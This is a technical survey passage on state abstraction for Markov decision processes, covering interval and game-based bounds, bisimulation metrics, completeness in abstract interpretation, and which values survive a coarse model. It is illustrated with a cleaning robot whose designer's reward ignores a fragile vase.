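The robot now chooses fast cleaning and loses 0.15, which is within the guarantee's limit of 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56. Because it assumes that every clean room has a broken vase, it compares plans only by their chance of producing a clean room, and fast cleaning has the higher chance. Assuming the worst about the outcomes inside a block can therefore lead an agent to take a real risk that the block hides. Splitting the block fixes this, but more pessimism about its outcomes does not.

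### How tight the ranges are in practice

Small changes in how an analyser merges states can have large effects on the ranges. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) analyses a program that tries to receive up to 100 packets. The connection breaks with probability 0.01 at each attempt. If it breaks before any packet has arrived, the environment determines whether the program fails or starts again. The probability of failure is therefore 0 if the environment always allows a restart and 0.01 if it never does. The concrete model has more than 400 states.

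The analyser represents the number of packets as an interval and uses widening, a shortcut that replaces a growing bound with infinity. At first it put the highest probability of failure between 0.01 and 1, and the lowest between 0 and 1. These ranges were wide because the widened interval, "0 or more packets", merges the case where no packet has arrived, in which the program can fail, with the cases where it cannot fail. Delaying the widening until the second pass through the loop narrowed the ranges to exactly 0.01 for the highest probability and 0 to 0.01 for the lowest.

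The intervals in this method may overlap, so a concrete state can belong to several coarse ones. Wachter and Zhang's proof relies on blocks that do not overlap, so Esparza and Gaiser had to prove the bounds differently. Allowing overlap helped on some programs. On two small examples with loops, Esparza and Gaiser's method found the exact probability in under ten seconds, while PASS had not finished after ten minutes. PASS did better on Zeroconf, so the best vocabulary for a coarse model depends on the system.

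Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the blocks according to which facts about a state matter for a given goal. They first compute the best achievable probability for every concrete state and pick out a set of states, such as those with high values. They then look for causes, which are minimal combinations of facts that guarantee a state belongs to this set, and group states that satisfy the same causes into one block. In their example, an electric taxi must not run out of battery. Its position and battery level matter, but whether it has a passenger does not, so the coarse model can ignore the passenger.

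Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of building a coarse model from the same blocks. The first, like the model of Abel and colleagues, averages the transition probabilities within each block, and it uses equal weights. The second records the lowest and highest probability of each transition, and the third is the game.

| Coarse model | Guarantee | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | None | Near-perfect policies in almost half of the experiments, but no protection against very bad ones |
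| Probability intervals | Range contains the true value | A range of 0 to 1 on about half of the benchmarks |
| Game | Range contains the true value | Narrower ranges, often a single point, and slightly better policies |

The weighted average can be too low or too high. In one of their examples, the best probability of reaching the goal is 0.6. Merging two states lowers the model's estimate to 0.5, and merging a third state with them raises it to 1.

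A hallway with a charger in the middle shows why the game can give tighter bounds than the interval model. Suppose one block contains the positions on both sides of the charger. In the game, the opponent picks a side and the robot then picks a direction, so the robot always reaches the charger. In the interval model, "go left" and "go right" each succeed with a probability between 0 and 1, so the worst case is 0 for both. But the game's better result holds only if the robot can tell which side it is on when it acts, so a robot that perceives only the block cannot carry out that plan.

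Most of the test models had between 1,000 and 50,000 states. The simplest way of grouping states by their causes kept less than 20% of them on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A slower method, which repeats the search for causes, gave better results, with narrow ranges on 10 benchmarks. However, the policies it found by planning for the worst case were good on only 5. One possible reason is that Schmidt and colleagues measure a policy's loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. When that gap is small, even a narrow range can contain the values of both.

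Their method also requires solving the whole concrete model before simplifying it, and some searches for causes had not finished after 12 hours. To avoid this, they found the causes in a small version of each system and used them to simplify larger versions. The larger models shrank to less than 20% of their size. The resulting policy was close to optimal on several of them, but on others it was much worse than in the small version, and sometimes as bad as the worst possible policy.

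## What does a bisimulation metric guarantee?

The ranges computed from a game show how far a given set of blocks can distort the value of a plan. Bisimulation is a criterion for choosing the blocks. Two states may share a block if they earn the same rewards and behave alike at every later step. States in a realistic model seldom meet this criterion exactly, so a bisimulation metric assigns a distance to every pair of states. The best returns achievable from two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

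### From matching moves to matching probabilities

David Park and Robin Milner introduced bisimulation around 1980 to define when two computing processes behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if, for every move from either one, the other has a move of the same kind, and the two moves lead to bisimilar states. Sangiorgi (2011) recounts in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* that logicians and set theorists discovered the idea at roughly the same time. If each block of a coarse model contains all the states bisimilar to one another and no others, every may transition is also a must transition.

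In 1991 Larsen and Skou extended bisimulation to systems that move at random. Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards in 2003, which gave the version for Markov decision processes. A partition of the states into blocks is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- R(s, a) = R(t, a)
- T(s, a, B) = T(t, a, B) for every block B

For each action a, all states s in a block have the same reward and the same total probability T(s, a, B) of moving into each block B, so any weighted average of these rewards and probabilities over the block gives the same coarse model.

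This coarse model achieves equal returns, the strongest of the three kinds of transfer. As Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, every policy of the coarse model, not only the best one, has the same return in both models. A coarse policy must treat bisimilar states alike, but the best coarse policy is still optimal in the concrete model.

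Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, found such blocks by adapting an algorithm for shrinking automata. Their version starts with a few large blocks and splits any block whose states differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of entering some other block. Each split can reveal new differences, so the algorithm repeats until no block needs splitting. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states.

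### Why exact bisimulation is fragile

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) shows the weakness of this definition with an example that has four states and one action. One state, v, gives a reward r, and the others give nothing. Two of the others, s and t, each have some probability of moving to v. If r is 0, all four states are bisimilar. If r is even slightly above 0, v is not bisimilar to the others, and s and t are bisimilar only if their probabilities of moving to v are exactly equal, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.500001 separate them just as completely as 0.5 and 0.9.

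The probabilities in a model usually come from measurements or estimates, so two states that behave identically in reality will almost never have identical probabilities in the model. An algorithm that merges only bisimilar states would merge very few of them. Dean, Givan and Leach had earlier grouped states with nearly equal probabilities, but the resulting coarse model has a range for each probability instead of a single number. Ferns and colleagues wanted a distance that changes smoothly with the rewards and probabilities.

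### A distance defined in terms of itself

The distance between two states has one part for their rewards and one for what happens next. In the form that Tao, Xu and You (2025) use in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, it is

d(s, t) = max_a { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W_d(T(s, a), T(t, a)) }

γ is the discount factor, T(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Ferns and colleagues give the reward and transition terms adjustable weights. With their usual weights, 1 − γ for rewards and γ for transitions, every distance is 1 − γ times the one defined above.

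The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between states. Moving an amount m from state i to state j costs m · d(i, j). If λ(i, j) is the amount that a plan moves from i to j, then

W_d(P, Q) = min_λ Σ_i,j λ(i, j) · d(i, j)

where the plan must take P(i) out of each state i and deliver Q(j) to each state j. Probability can also stay where it is, at no cost. For example, suppose P gives two states probabilities of 0.5 each, and Q gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The cheapest plan moves 0.2 from the second state to the first, so W_d is 0.2 times the distance between them. Panangaden and colleagues prefer the name "Kantorovich metric", and note that the more common name has no historical justification.

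The definition has d on both sides, but we can solve it by setting all distances to 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round gives the largest difference in immediate reward, the second adds discounted differences one step later, and so on. The distances rise towards a fixed point. Tao and colleagues show that after n rounds they are at most γⁿR̄/(1 − γ) too low, where R̄ is the largest difference in immediate reward. For γ = 0.9 and R̄ = 1, the error after a hundred rounds is below 0.0003.

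Ferns and colleagues prove that the final distance is 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar. In their four-state example, a tiny difference between the two probabilities now gives a tiny distance. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2005) later extended the metric to continuous states.

The drawback is that the metric takes a lot of computation. Each round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. The total work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so going from 100 states to 1,000 multiplies it by more than 10,000. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, judged that this had made the metric impractical for large problems.

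*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that the bisimulation distance between states s and t is, up to scaling, the best return an agent can guarantee in a game against an opponent. The game uses two copies of the MDP, one starting in s and the other in t. At each step, the agent sees both copies and picks an action for both, and it earns the difference between their rewards. The opponent tries to keep the agent's return low by choosing how to pair the copies' random next states, without changing the probabilities in either copy.

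### The robot's distances depend on the reward

To apply the metric to the cleaning robot, let each outcome pay its reward once and then lead to an end state that pays nothing. The distance between two outcomes is then just the difference between their rewards:

| Pair of outcomes | Distance under the cleaning reward | Distance under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and intact, clean and broken | 0 | 1 |
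| Clean and broken, dirty and intact | 1 | 0 |
| Clean and intact, dirty and intact | 1 | 1 |

The broken vase doesn't affect the cleaning reward, now or later, so it adds nothing to the distance between the two clean outcomes. They are bisimilar under that reward, which is why the designer's coarse model could merge them and still predict the reward's returns exactly.

Under the intended reward, the same two outcomes are as far apart as any pair in the example. The metric would instead let us merge the outcome where the room is clean but the vase is broken with the one where the room is dirty but the vase is intact, because people gave both a value of 0. So a different reward calls for different blocks, even though the room and the robot's actions are the same. A small distance between two states is evidence that merging them is harmless, but only for the reward used to compute that distance.

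### Close states have close best returns

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Ferns and colleagues' central result, in the scaling used here, is

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof computes both sides in rounds. Set V₀ = 0 and d₀ = 0 everywhere. Then let

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + γ Σ_u T(s, a, u) · Vₙ(u) }

and compute dₙ₊₁ from dₙ as above. Suppose that |Vₙ(i) − Vₙ(j)| ≤ dₙ(i, j) for all pairs of states, which is true at the start. For any plan λ that turns T(s, a) into T(t, a),

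Σ_u T(s, a, u)·Vₙ(u) − Σ_u T(t, a, u)·Vₙ(u) = Σ_i,j λ(i, j)·(Vₙ(i) − Vₙ(j)) ≤ Σ_i,j λ(i, j)·dₙ(i, j)

The equality holds because the marginals of λ are the two next-state distributions. Choosing λ to minimize the last sum makes that sum equal to the Wasserstein distance. The two states' values for the same action therefore differ by at most the reward difference plus γ times that distance, which is at most dₙ₊₁(s, t). The maximum over actions cannot differ by more than the largest difference for a single action, so |Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ₊₁(t)| ≤ dₙ₊₁(s, t). Repeating the argument for each n and taking the limit gives the result.

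The true difference in returns can be much smaller than the distance. Suppose the robot works in two rooms, and fast cleaning breaks the vase with probability 0.5 in one and 0.3 in the other. Careful cleaning works equally well in both. Under the intended reward, careful cleaning adds nothing to the distance between the two starting states. For fast cleaning, the optimal transport plan moves probability 0.2 between outcomes at distance 1, so the starting states are 0.2γ apart. But careful cleaning is the best choice in both rooms and returns 0.8γ in each, so the best returns are equal.

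The gap arises because the metric takes the maximum over all actions, including those a good policy never uses. If fast cleaning were the robot's only option, the best returns would be 0.5γ and 0.7γ, and the bound would be exact. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) call this tendency to overstate differences the metric's pessimism.

### What merging costs

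Now suppose we merge states that are close but not bisimilar, and the coarse model averages their rewards and transition probabilities with equal weights. Let g(s) be the average distance from s to the states in its block, counting s itself, and let V̂* be the best return in the coarse model. Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V̂*(φ(s)) − V*(s)| ≤ g(s) + (γ / (1 − γ)) · max_u g(u)

The term g(s) covers the error from averaging at the first step. Every later step can add an error of up to the largest g in the model, discounted by γ, γ² and so on, and these factors sum to γ/(1 − γ).

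We can try this on the designer's blocks, using the intended reward and γ = 0.9. Averaging gives the merged clean state a reward of 0.5. The coarse model then predicts a return of 0.45 for fast cleaning and 0.36 for careful cleaning, so the robot still chooses fast, even though the reward now depends on the vase. The best true return is 0.72, so the coarse model's best return is 0.27 too low. The bound allows an error of 4.5, which is too loose to be useful here because no return exceeds 1. It allows for a new averaging error at every future step, but the robot enters a merged block only once per run.

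Ferns and colleagues saw the same pattern on a 5-by-5 grid. The bound became looser as the discount factor rose, though its curve had much the same shape as the curve of actual errors. They also tried another metric, which measures how much probability differs between two distributions but ignores how similar the destination states are. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high discount factors it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them, so it was a poor guide to which states to merge first.

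Tao and colleagues halve an earlier bound for coarse models that copy the rewards and transitions of one representative state per block. If every state is within δ of its representative, the error in the best return is at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01, this still allows an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and of 1 at γ = 0.99.

These bounds apply to the return that the coarse model predicts, and the loss from carrying out its best policy can exceed them. The proof above shows that if two states are δ apart, their optimal returns differ by at most δ for every first action. Abel and colleagues require this condition for merging states, so their bound on the loss applies, with ε = δ, if no two states in a block are more than δ apart.

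As γ approaches 1, all of these bounds grow without limit. Tao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work, since many real tasks require a good long-run average rather than a good discounted sum. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) develops metrics without discounting.

### Returns under a policy that is not optimal

The bound on V* does not extend to every policy. Suppose a robot always enters room X if it starts on the left and room Y if it starts on the right. In either room, pressing a button earns 1, waiting earns 0, and then the run ends. X and Y are bisimilar, and so are the two starting positions. If a coarse model merges the starting positions but keeps the rooms separate, any two states in the same block are therefore at distance 0.

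Under the policy "press in X, wait in Y", the coarse model with equal weights predicts a return of 0.5γ from the merged start, but the true return is γ from the left and 0 from the right. This error contradicts a theorem in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008), which extends the merging bound to every policy of the coarse model. Its proof assumes that close states have close returns under the policy, which is true of an optimal policy but not of this one. Merging X and Y as well makes the blocks an exact bisimulation and removes the error.

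The transfer condition, "returns within ε", applies to every policy. Small distances inside the blocks show only that the coarse model predicts the best achievable return closely. It may still misrank two mediocre policies, or mispredict the return of a policy from an imperfect planner.

To certify one particular policy, we can use a distance that Castro defined for this purpose. It replaces the maximum over actions with the policy's own behaviour:

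d_π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · W(T^π(s), T^π(t); d_π)

where R^π and T^π are the expected reward and the next-state distribution when the agent follows π. This distance bounds the difference between the returns of π from the two states. For "press in X, wait in Y", it is 1 between the rooms and γ between the starting positions, so it reveals the problem. It also removes the pessimism in the two rooms with vases: the starting states are at distance 0 for a policy of careful cleaning, and at distance 0.2γ for one of fast cleaning, which is exactly the difference in its returns.

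The guarantee from a fixed-policy distance applies only to the policy π. If the agent learns a better policy or makes a new plan in the coarse model, the distances must be recomputed. This kind of distance is therefore better suited to checking a finished policy than to building a model for an agent to plan in.

### Matching different actions

Ordinary bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it can miss a symmetry. In a hallway with a charger in the middle, going right from the left end is equivalent to going left from the right end, but the two ends are not bisimilar. Taylor and colleagues use lax bisimulation, which lets each action in one state match any action in the other. To compute the corresponding metric, we match every action in either state to the closest action in the other, then take the largest of the resulting distances. The lax distance is never greater than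 the ordinary one, and it still bounds the difference between best returns.

Taylor and colleagues tested the lax metric on a cross-shaped grid with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. No two of the 25 cells are bisimilar. As they allowed larger metric distances, the number of blocks quickly fell to six or seven, close to the natural grouping by number of steps from the centre. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

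A coarse policy for the hallway might be "go towards the charger". To carry it out, the robot needs a table that translates the policy into "left" or "right" for each concrete state. The certificate covers the abstraction map and this translation together.

The lax distance between the two rooms with vases is still 0.2γ. Fast cleaning in the riskier room leaves the vase intact 50% of the time, and its closest match in the other room is still fast cleaning, which leaves the vase intact 70% of the time.

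### Comparing a model with its target

So far both states have belonged to the same MDP, but a coarse model and its concrete model are two different MDPs. The most direct check is to measure the distance between a concrete state and the coarse state that represents it. Castro and Precup used such distances to decide which actions to carry over from a small task to a larger one. According to Tao and colleagues, Castro and Precup's guarantee covers only the optimal policy of the small task, and it accounts for the effect of a single action but not the long-term effects of following the policy.

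Tao and colleagues' generalised bisimulation metric keeps the original formula but takes the rewards and transitions of state s from one MDP and those of state t from another. It still bounds the difference between the best returns from s and t. They also prove a triangle inequality for three MDPs, which says that the distance between a state in the first and a state in the third is at most the sum of their distances to any state in the second. If every coarse state is within 0.1 of the concrete states it represents, and each of those is within 0.2 of its counterpart in a more detailed model, then every coarse state is within 0.3 of its counterparts in the more detailed model.

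The metric also bounds the loss from using a policy in a model other than the one it came from. If π is optimal in the coarse model and the agent follows it in the concrete model, then from any state

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) · max_s d(φ(s), s)

If π is not optimal in the coarse model, the bound gains a term proportional to π's loss in that model. In the carpet example, fast cleaning always works in the coarse model but works only 60% of the time on carpet. Under the cleaning reward, the coarse start and the carpeted start are 0.4γ apart. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 7.2, but the robot loses only 0.18 by cleaning fast instead of carefully.

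*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends their earlier work to allow different sets of actions, and tests the bound on random pairs of MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The bound held in all 100 trials at each of three discount factors, while an earlier measure without proven metric properties sometimes fell below the true loss. The loss also never exceeded twice the largest distance, which is the bound without its factor of 1/(1 − γ). Dropping that factor would reduce the carpet bound from 7.2 to 0.72, but Tao and colleagues have not proved that the smaller bound always holds.

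A bisimulation metric can be used to compare a simulator with the place where a robot will work. Deng and Hanna (2026) point out in *BIFROST* that this comparison requires access to the true states of both, which a robot with a camera does not have, so they train a neural network to approximate it from observations.

Comparing two MDPs can also expose a mistake in the reward, because each MDP has its own. If the cleaning robot's coarse model keeps the designer's reward and the concrete model uses the intended one, the coarse state "clean" is at distance 0 from the clean room with an intact vase and at distance 1 from the clean room with a broken vase. The two starting states are 0.5γ apart, entirely because of fast cleaning. If both models used the designer's reward, all these distances would be 0. The metric can therefore detect the designer's mistake, but only after someone has specified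 the intended reward in the concrete model.

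## Which values survive a given abstraction?

Designers often already have the blocks and need to know which goals they can safely define on them. A bisimulation metric addresses the reverse problem, starting from a reward and showing which states can share a block. An intended value transfers exactly if all states in a block have the same value and the same probability of moving to each block. Galois connections and bisimulation both lead to this test, because a bisimulation is a set of blocks for which the analysis of a Galois connection loses nothing.

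### When a coarse analysis loses nothing

A valid coarse step f# never misses an outcome of the concrete step f, but it may add outcomes that cannot happen. It is complete if, for every set c of concrete states,

α(f(c)) = f#(α(c))

In other words, taking the step and then describing the result gives the same answer as describing c first and then taking the coarse step. Ranzato and Tapparo also use a condition called forward completeness, which requires that for every description a

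f(γ(a)) = γ(f#(a))

This means that f#(a) fits exactly the states that f produces, and no others.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the descriptions are sets of signs and f squares an integer. This step is complete, because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. It is not forward complete, because the squares of the positive integers are 1, 4, 9 and so on, while "positive" also covers 2 and 3. Adding real numbers is forward complete but not complete. The signs of a positive and a negative number do not determine the sign of their sum, but the possible sums are all the real numbers, which is exactly the set that "any sign" describes. Ranzato and Tapparo give this example for integers, but integer addition is not forward complete, because no two positive integers add up to 1.

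Whether a complete step exists depends only on the descriptions. If any coarse step is complete, the best valid step α∘f∘γ is complete too, so if the best step loses information, the designer has to change the descriptions. This may mean adding new ones without end. To make squaring forward-complete, for example, we would have to add a description for the squares, then the fourth powers, then the eighth powers, and so on.

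### Bisimulation as completeness

In a model of a robot, the basic facts are labels such as "clean" or "vase intact", and each label holds in some set of states. Let pre(X) be the set of states that can move into X in one step. Ranzato and Tapparo prove that a partition is a bisimulation exactly when it is forward complete for the labels and for pre. This amounts to two requirements:

- **Labels:** the states that carry a label always make up a union of whole blocks.
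- **Moves:** for every block B, pre(B) is a union of whole blocks.

The requirement on moves means that if one state can move into a block B, every state in its own block can too. Together with equal labels, this is the definition of bisimulation for systems without probabilities. The requirement on moves also makes the ordinary forward step complete. For a single state s, α(f({s})) is the set of blocks that s can enter, and completeness requires this set to be the same for every state in the block of s.

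A coarse model strongly preserves a property if the property holds in the coarse model exactly when it holds in the concrete one. If a check fails on the coarse model, the property therefore fails in the concrete model too. When every state has finitely many possible next states, bisimulation strongly preserves every property that can be written in CTL. CTL is a standard language for properties such as "the room always ends up clean" and "wherever the robot gets to, it can still return to its charger".

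The Hennessy–Milner theorem shows that coarser blocks could not do the same. Under the same finiteness condition, two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas of a small language built from the labels, "and", "not" and "some next state satisfies this formula". So if two states are not bisimilar, some formula is true of one and false of the other. If "clean" is the robot's only label, no formula separates the clean room with an intact vase from the clean room with a broken one. If the designer adds the label "vase intact", that label alone separates them.

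Coarser blocks can preserve a smaller set of properties. Ranzato and Tapparo use the example of a British traffic light, which goes from red to red-and-amber, green, amber and back to red. If the first two states form a block called "stop" and the other two form a block called "go", then two steps always take the light from one block to the other. The blocks therefore determine where the light will be after any even number of steps. But they are not a bisimulation, because red moves to another stop state while red-and-amber moves to a go state. No choice of one-step transitions between "stop" and "go" gives the right two-step answers. For example, if each block leads only to the other, two steps lead back to the starting block. A planner that moves through the coarse model one step at a time can therefore get a property wrong even when the blocks preserve it.

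### From values to distances and back

Beohar, Gurke and colleagues (2022), in *Hennessy-Milner Theorems via Galois Connections*, extend this link from yes-or-no properties to numbers. Their Galois connection relates sets of values to distances, where a value is any function that gives each state a number from 0 to 1. One map turns a set F of values into the distance that those values can detect:

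dist(F)(s, t) = the largest |f(s) − f(t)| over all f in F

(for an infinite set, the supremum). The other map turns a distance d into all the values that never change faster than d:

vals(d) = all f with |f(s) − f(t)| ≤ d(s, t) for every s and t

The law that connects them is

dist(F) ≤ d if and only if F ⊆ vals(d)

Both sides mean that no value in F differs between two states by more than the distance between them.

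The robot can reach two clean outcomes, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. If F contains only "clean", the distance between them is 0, and vals returns only values that rate them equally. Adding "vase intact" to F increases the distance to 1.

Going from F to a distance and back usually gives a larger set than F. Beohar and colleagues prove that the larger set contains everything we can compute from the values in F with an operation whose result never changes by more than its most-changed input. Averages, minimums and maximums qualify, but sums do not. The intended value "clean with the vase intact" is the minimum of "clean" and "vase intact", so a distance computed for those two values also limits how fast it can change. Their sum can change up to twice as fast. Going from a distance to values and back always returns the same distance.

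Beohar and colleagues use this connection to derive a numerical Hennessy–Milner theorem, in which the bisimulation distance between two states is the largest difference between the values that any one formula gives them. The derivation needs a compatibility condition. If we enlarge a set of values with the operations above and then build formulas about the next step, the results must lie in the set we get by building the formulas first and enlarging afterwards.

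Their theorem covers systems that move nondeterministically, without probabilities. In a Markov decision process, the Wasserstein distance W_d plays a similar role. By Kantorovich's duality theorem, W_d between two distributions is the largest amount by which the average of any value in vals(d) differs between them. The results of two actions are therefore far apart only if the average of some value in vals(d) differs greatly between them.

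### Two conditions for a value to transfer

We can now state the test for a Markov decision process. Let R*(s, a) be the intended reward for action a in state s. For any two states s and t in the same block and every action a, we check two conditions:

- **The value is constant on blocks:** R*(s, a) = R*(t, a).
- **The dynamics respect the blocks:** T(s, a, B) = T(t, a, B) for every block B.

These are the conditions for a bisimulation, with the intended reward in place of the agent's, so a coarse model that uses the intended reward predicts the true return of every coarse policy. To see why, let Vₙ be the return over the next n steps. V₀ is 0 everywhere, so it is constant on blocks. If Vₙ is constant on blocks and a is the action that the policy prescribes in the block of s, then

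Vₙ₊₁(s) = R*(s, a) + γ Σ_B T(s, a, B) · Vₙ(B)

where γ is again the discount factor. Everything on the right depends only on the block of s, so Vₙ₊₁ is constant on blocks too. The lower and upper bounds that Wachter and Zhang's method computes then coincide, because the smallest and largest values in each block are the same.

The conditions may also hold only approximately. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most ε within a block, and that we can match the block probabilities of any two states in a block by moving at most δ of probability. Let e be the largest error in the predicted return of a coarse policy. The reward contributes at most ε to e. The misplaced probability contributes at most γδ/(1 − γ), because no two returns differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), and later errors contribute at most γe. Solving for e gives

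e ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.01, the reward term is 0.1 and the dynamics term is 0.9, on a scale where the largest return is 10. Small errors in the dynamics can therefore affect the return much more than equally small errors in the reward. Unlike the metric's bound on the best return, this bound covers every coarse policy.

In the cleaning robot's original model, every outcome leads to the same end state, so the dynamics respect the blocks. Whether a value transfers then depends only on whether it treats the two clean outcomes alike:

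| Value | Clean, intact | Clean, broken | Dirty, intact | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Clean room, half credit for trying | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Clean room and vase intact | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

A value that is constant on each block can still fail to transfer if the same action, taken from two states in one block, leads to other blocks with different probabilities. Suppose the robot works for two days, and people want only a clean room, worth one point per day. On the second day the robot always succeeds, unless glass from a broken vase jams its wheels and leaves the room dirty. Cleaning fast on the first day then earns an average of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, and cleaning carefully earns 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

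The coarse model has to average over the two clean states. If it gives the state with the intact vase a weight of w, it predicts 1 + w points for fast cleaning and 0.8 + 0.8w + 0.2 = 1 + 0.8w for careful cleaning. No choice of w puts careful cleaning ahead. The designer who cares only about cleanliness still needs a model that includes the vase, because the vase affects how clean the room will be later.

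### A single reward needs less

The two conditions are sufficient for a value to transfer, but an agent with one fixed reward can often plan well without them. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the known criteria for merging states in a hierarchy from fine to coarse. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, restate several of them as conditions on which function must be equal within a block. Four levels of the hierarchy are:

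| What states in a block have in common | Example | Is the coarse model's best policy optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of entering each block | Two identical rooms | Yes, and all coarse returns are exact |
| The best return after each first action | A robot with an old brush or a new one | Yes |
| The best return, and an action that achieves it | Two rooms with different risks to the vase | Yes |
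| A best action | A clean room with the vase intact or broken | Not always |

In the brush example, the old brush always leaves the room half clean, which is worth 0.5. The new brush leaves the room either clean, which is worth 1, or dirty, which is worth 0, with equal probability. The two starting states are not bisimilar, but cleaning has an average value of 0.5 in both.

Ignoring the discount, careful cleaning returns 0.8 in both rooms with vases, while fast cleaning returns 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other. A coarse model that merges the rooms gives fast cleaning a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.7, which is below 0.8 whatever the weights, so careful cleaning is still the best action. The general proof uses the same idea. When all states in a block share a best return and an action that achieves it, averaging leaves that action's return unchanged and cannot raise any other action's return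 above it, because no other action was better in any of the states.

Merged states need to share more than a best action, as the original robot shows. Once the room is clean, the robot has nothing left to do, so the same actions are best whether or not the vase is broken. But the two states have different values, and a coarse model that merges them and averages their values with equal weight still picks fast cleaning.

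Grimm, Barreto and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if looking one step ahead gives the same result in both:

r_π + γP_π v = r̃_π + γP̃_π v

r_π is the expected reward under policy π, P_π v is the average of v over the next state, and the tildes mark the second model. A model in which the new brush always leaves the room half clean would be wrong about what happens but value equivalent for the values above. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value equivalent, and if the sets include every policy and function, only models with the true rewards and probabilities remain.

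These coarser criteria stop working when the reward changes. If people decide that a half-clean room is worth only 0.2, the old brush returns 0.2 and the new one still returns 0.5. In the rooms with vases, suppose people decide that a clean room with a broken vase is worth 0.5 instead of 0. Fast cleaning now returns 0.75 in the riskier room and 0.85 in the other, while careful cleaning still returns 0.8 in both. Careful cleaning is now best in the riskier room and fast cleaning in the other, but a coarse policy has to choose the same action in both, so it loses 0.05 in one of them.

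### Can one model serve every reward?

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, try to define bisimulation so that it doesn't depend on one reward. They pair each state s with a goal state g and give a reward of 1 for moving into g and 0 otherwise. Two pairs are equivalent if every action earns the same reward from both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent pairs. A robot could then treat closing a red drawer and closing a blue one as the same task.

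They claim that the resulting representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state, provided that every state is a possible goal. With finitely many states, any such reward is a weighted sum of goals, with some weight α_k for reaching state k. The return of a fixed policy π is the same weighted sum of its returns for the separate goals. If the weights are not negative, it follows that

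|V_R^π(s) − V_R^π(t)| ≤ Σ_k α_k · d^π(s, k; t, k)

where d^π is the distance between state-goal pairs under π.

This bound is correct for a fixed policy, but it does not establish the broader claim. The method that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train compares only the actions that its goal-reaching policy takes, and the best action for a combination of goals may not be the best for any single goal. Suppose a robot starting in state s or t can end up at charger X, at charger Y or in the hallway:

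| Action | Result from s | Result from t |
|---|---|---|
| Head for X | X 50%, hallway 50% | The same |
| Head for Y | Y 50%, hallway 50% | The same |
| Search | X 45%, Y 45%, hallway 10% | X 20%, Y 20%, hallway 60% |
| Wait | Hallway 100% | The same |

For each single goal, the best action is to head for X, head for Y or wait, and each has the same results from s as from t. The robot never needs to search, so s and t are at distance 0 for all three goals. The robot can't return to s or t, so including them as goals adds no distance if the policy waits. But if people are happy with either charger, searching is best from s, where it succeeds 90% of the time. From t it succeeds only 40% of the time, and heading for one charger is better. A representation that merges s and t cannot support the best policy for this reward.

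The experiments test only goal-reaching, so they do not settle which other values survive the abstraction. In a simulated task with drawers and a button, the robot received an example of a similar task instead of a picture of its goal. It succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the best alternative method.

Comparing every action, as the original definition does, closes the gap but lets far fewer states be merged. The expected reward for goal g after action a is T(s, a, g), the probability of moving from s to g. If s and t are equivalent for every goal, then T(s, a, g) = T(t, a, g) for every action a and every individual state g. Each action must therefore give the same distribution over next states from both s and t.

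Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, reach essentially the same condition with a different goal. The coarse state must contain enough information to predict the full concrete state after each of the agent's skills, which are actions that may take many steps. They place no condition on the reward because they want a model that an agent can reuse for many tasks. They prove that their condition is necessary and sufficient for simulated runs in the coarse model to give the same distribution over concrete states as the concrete model.

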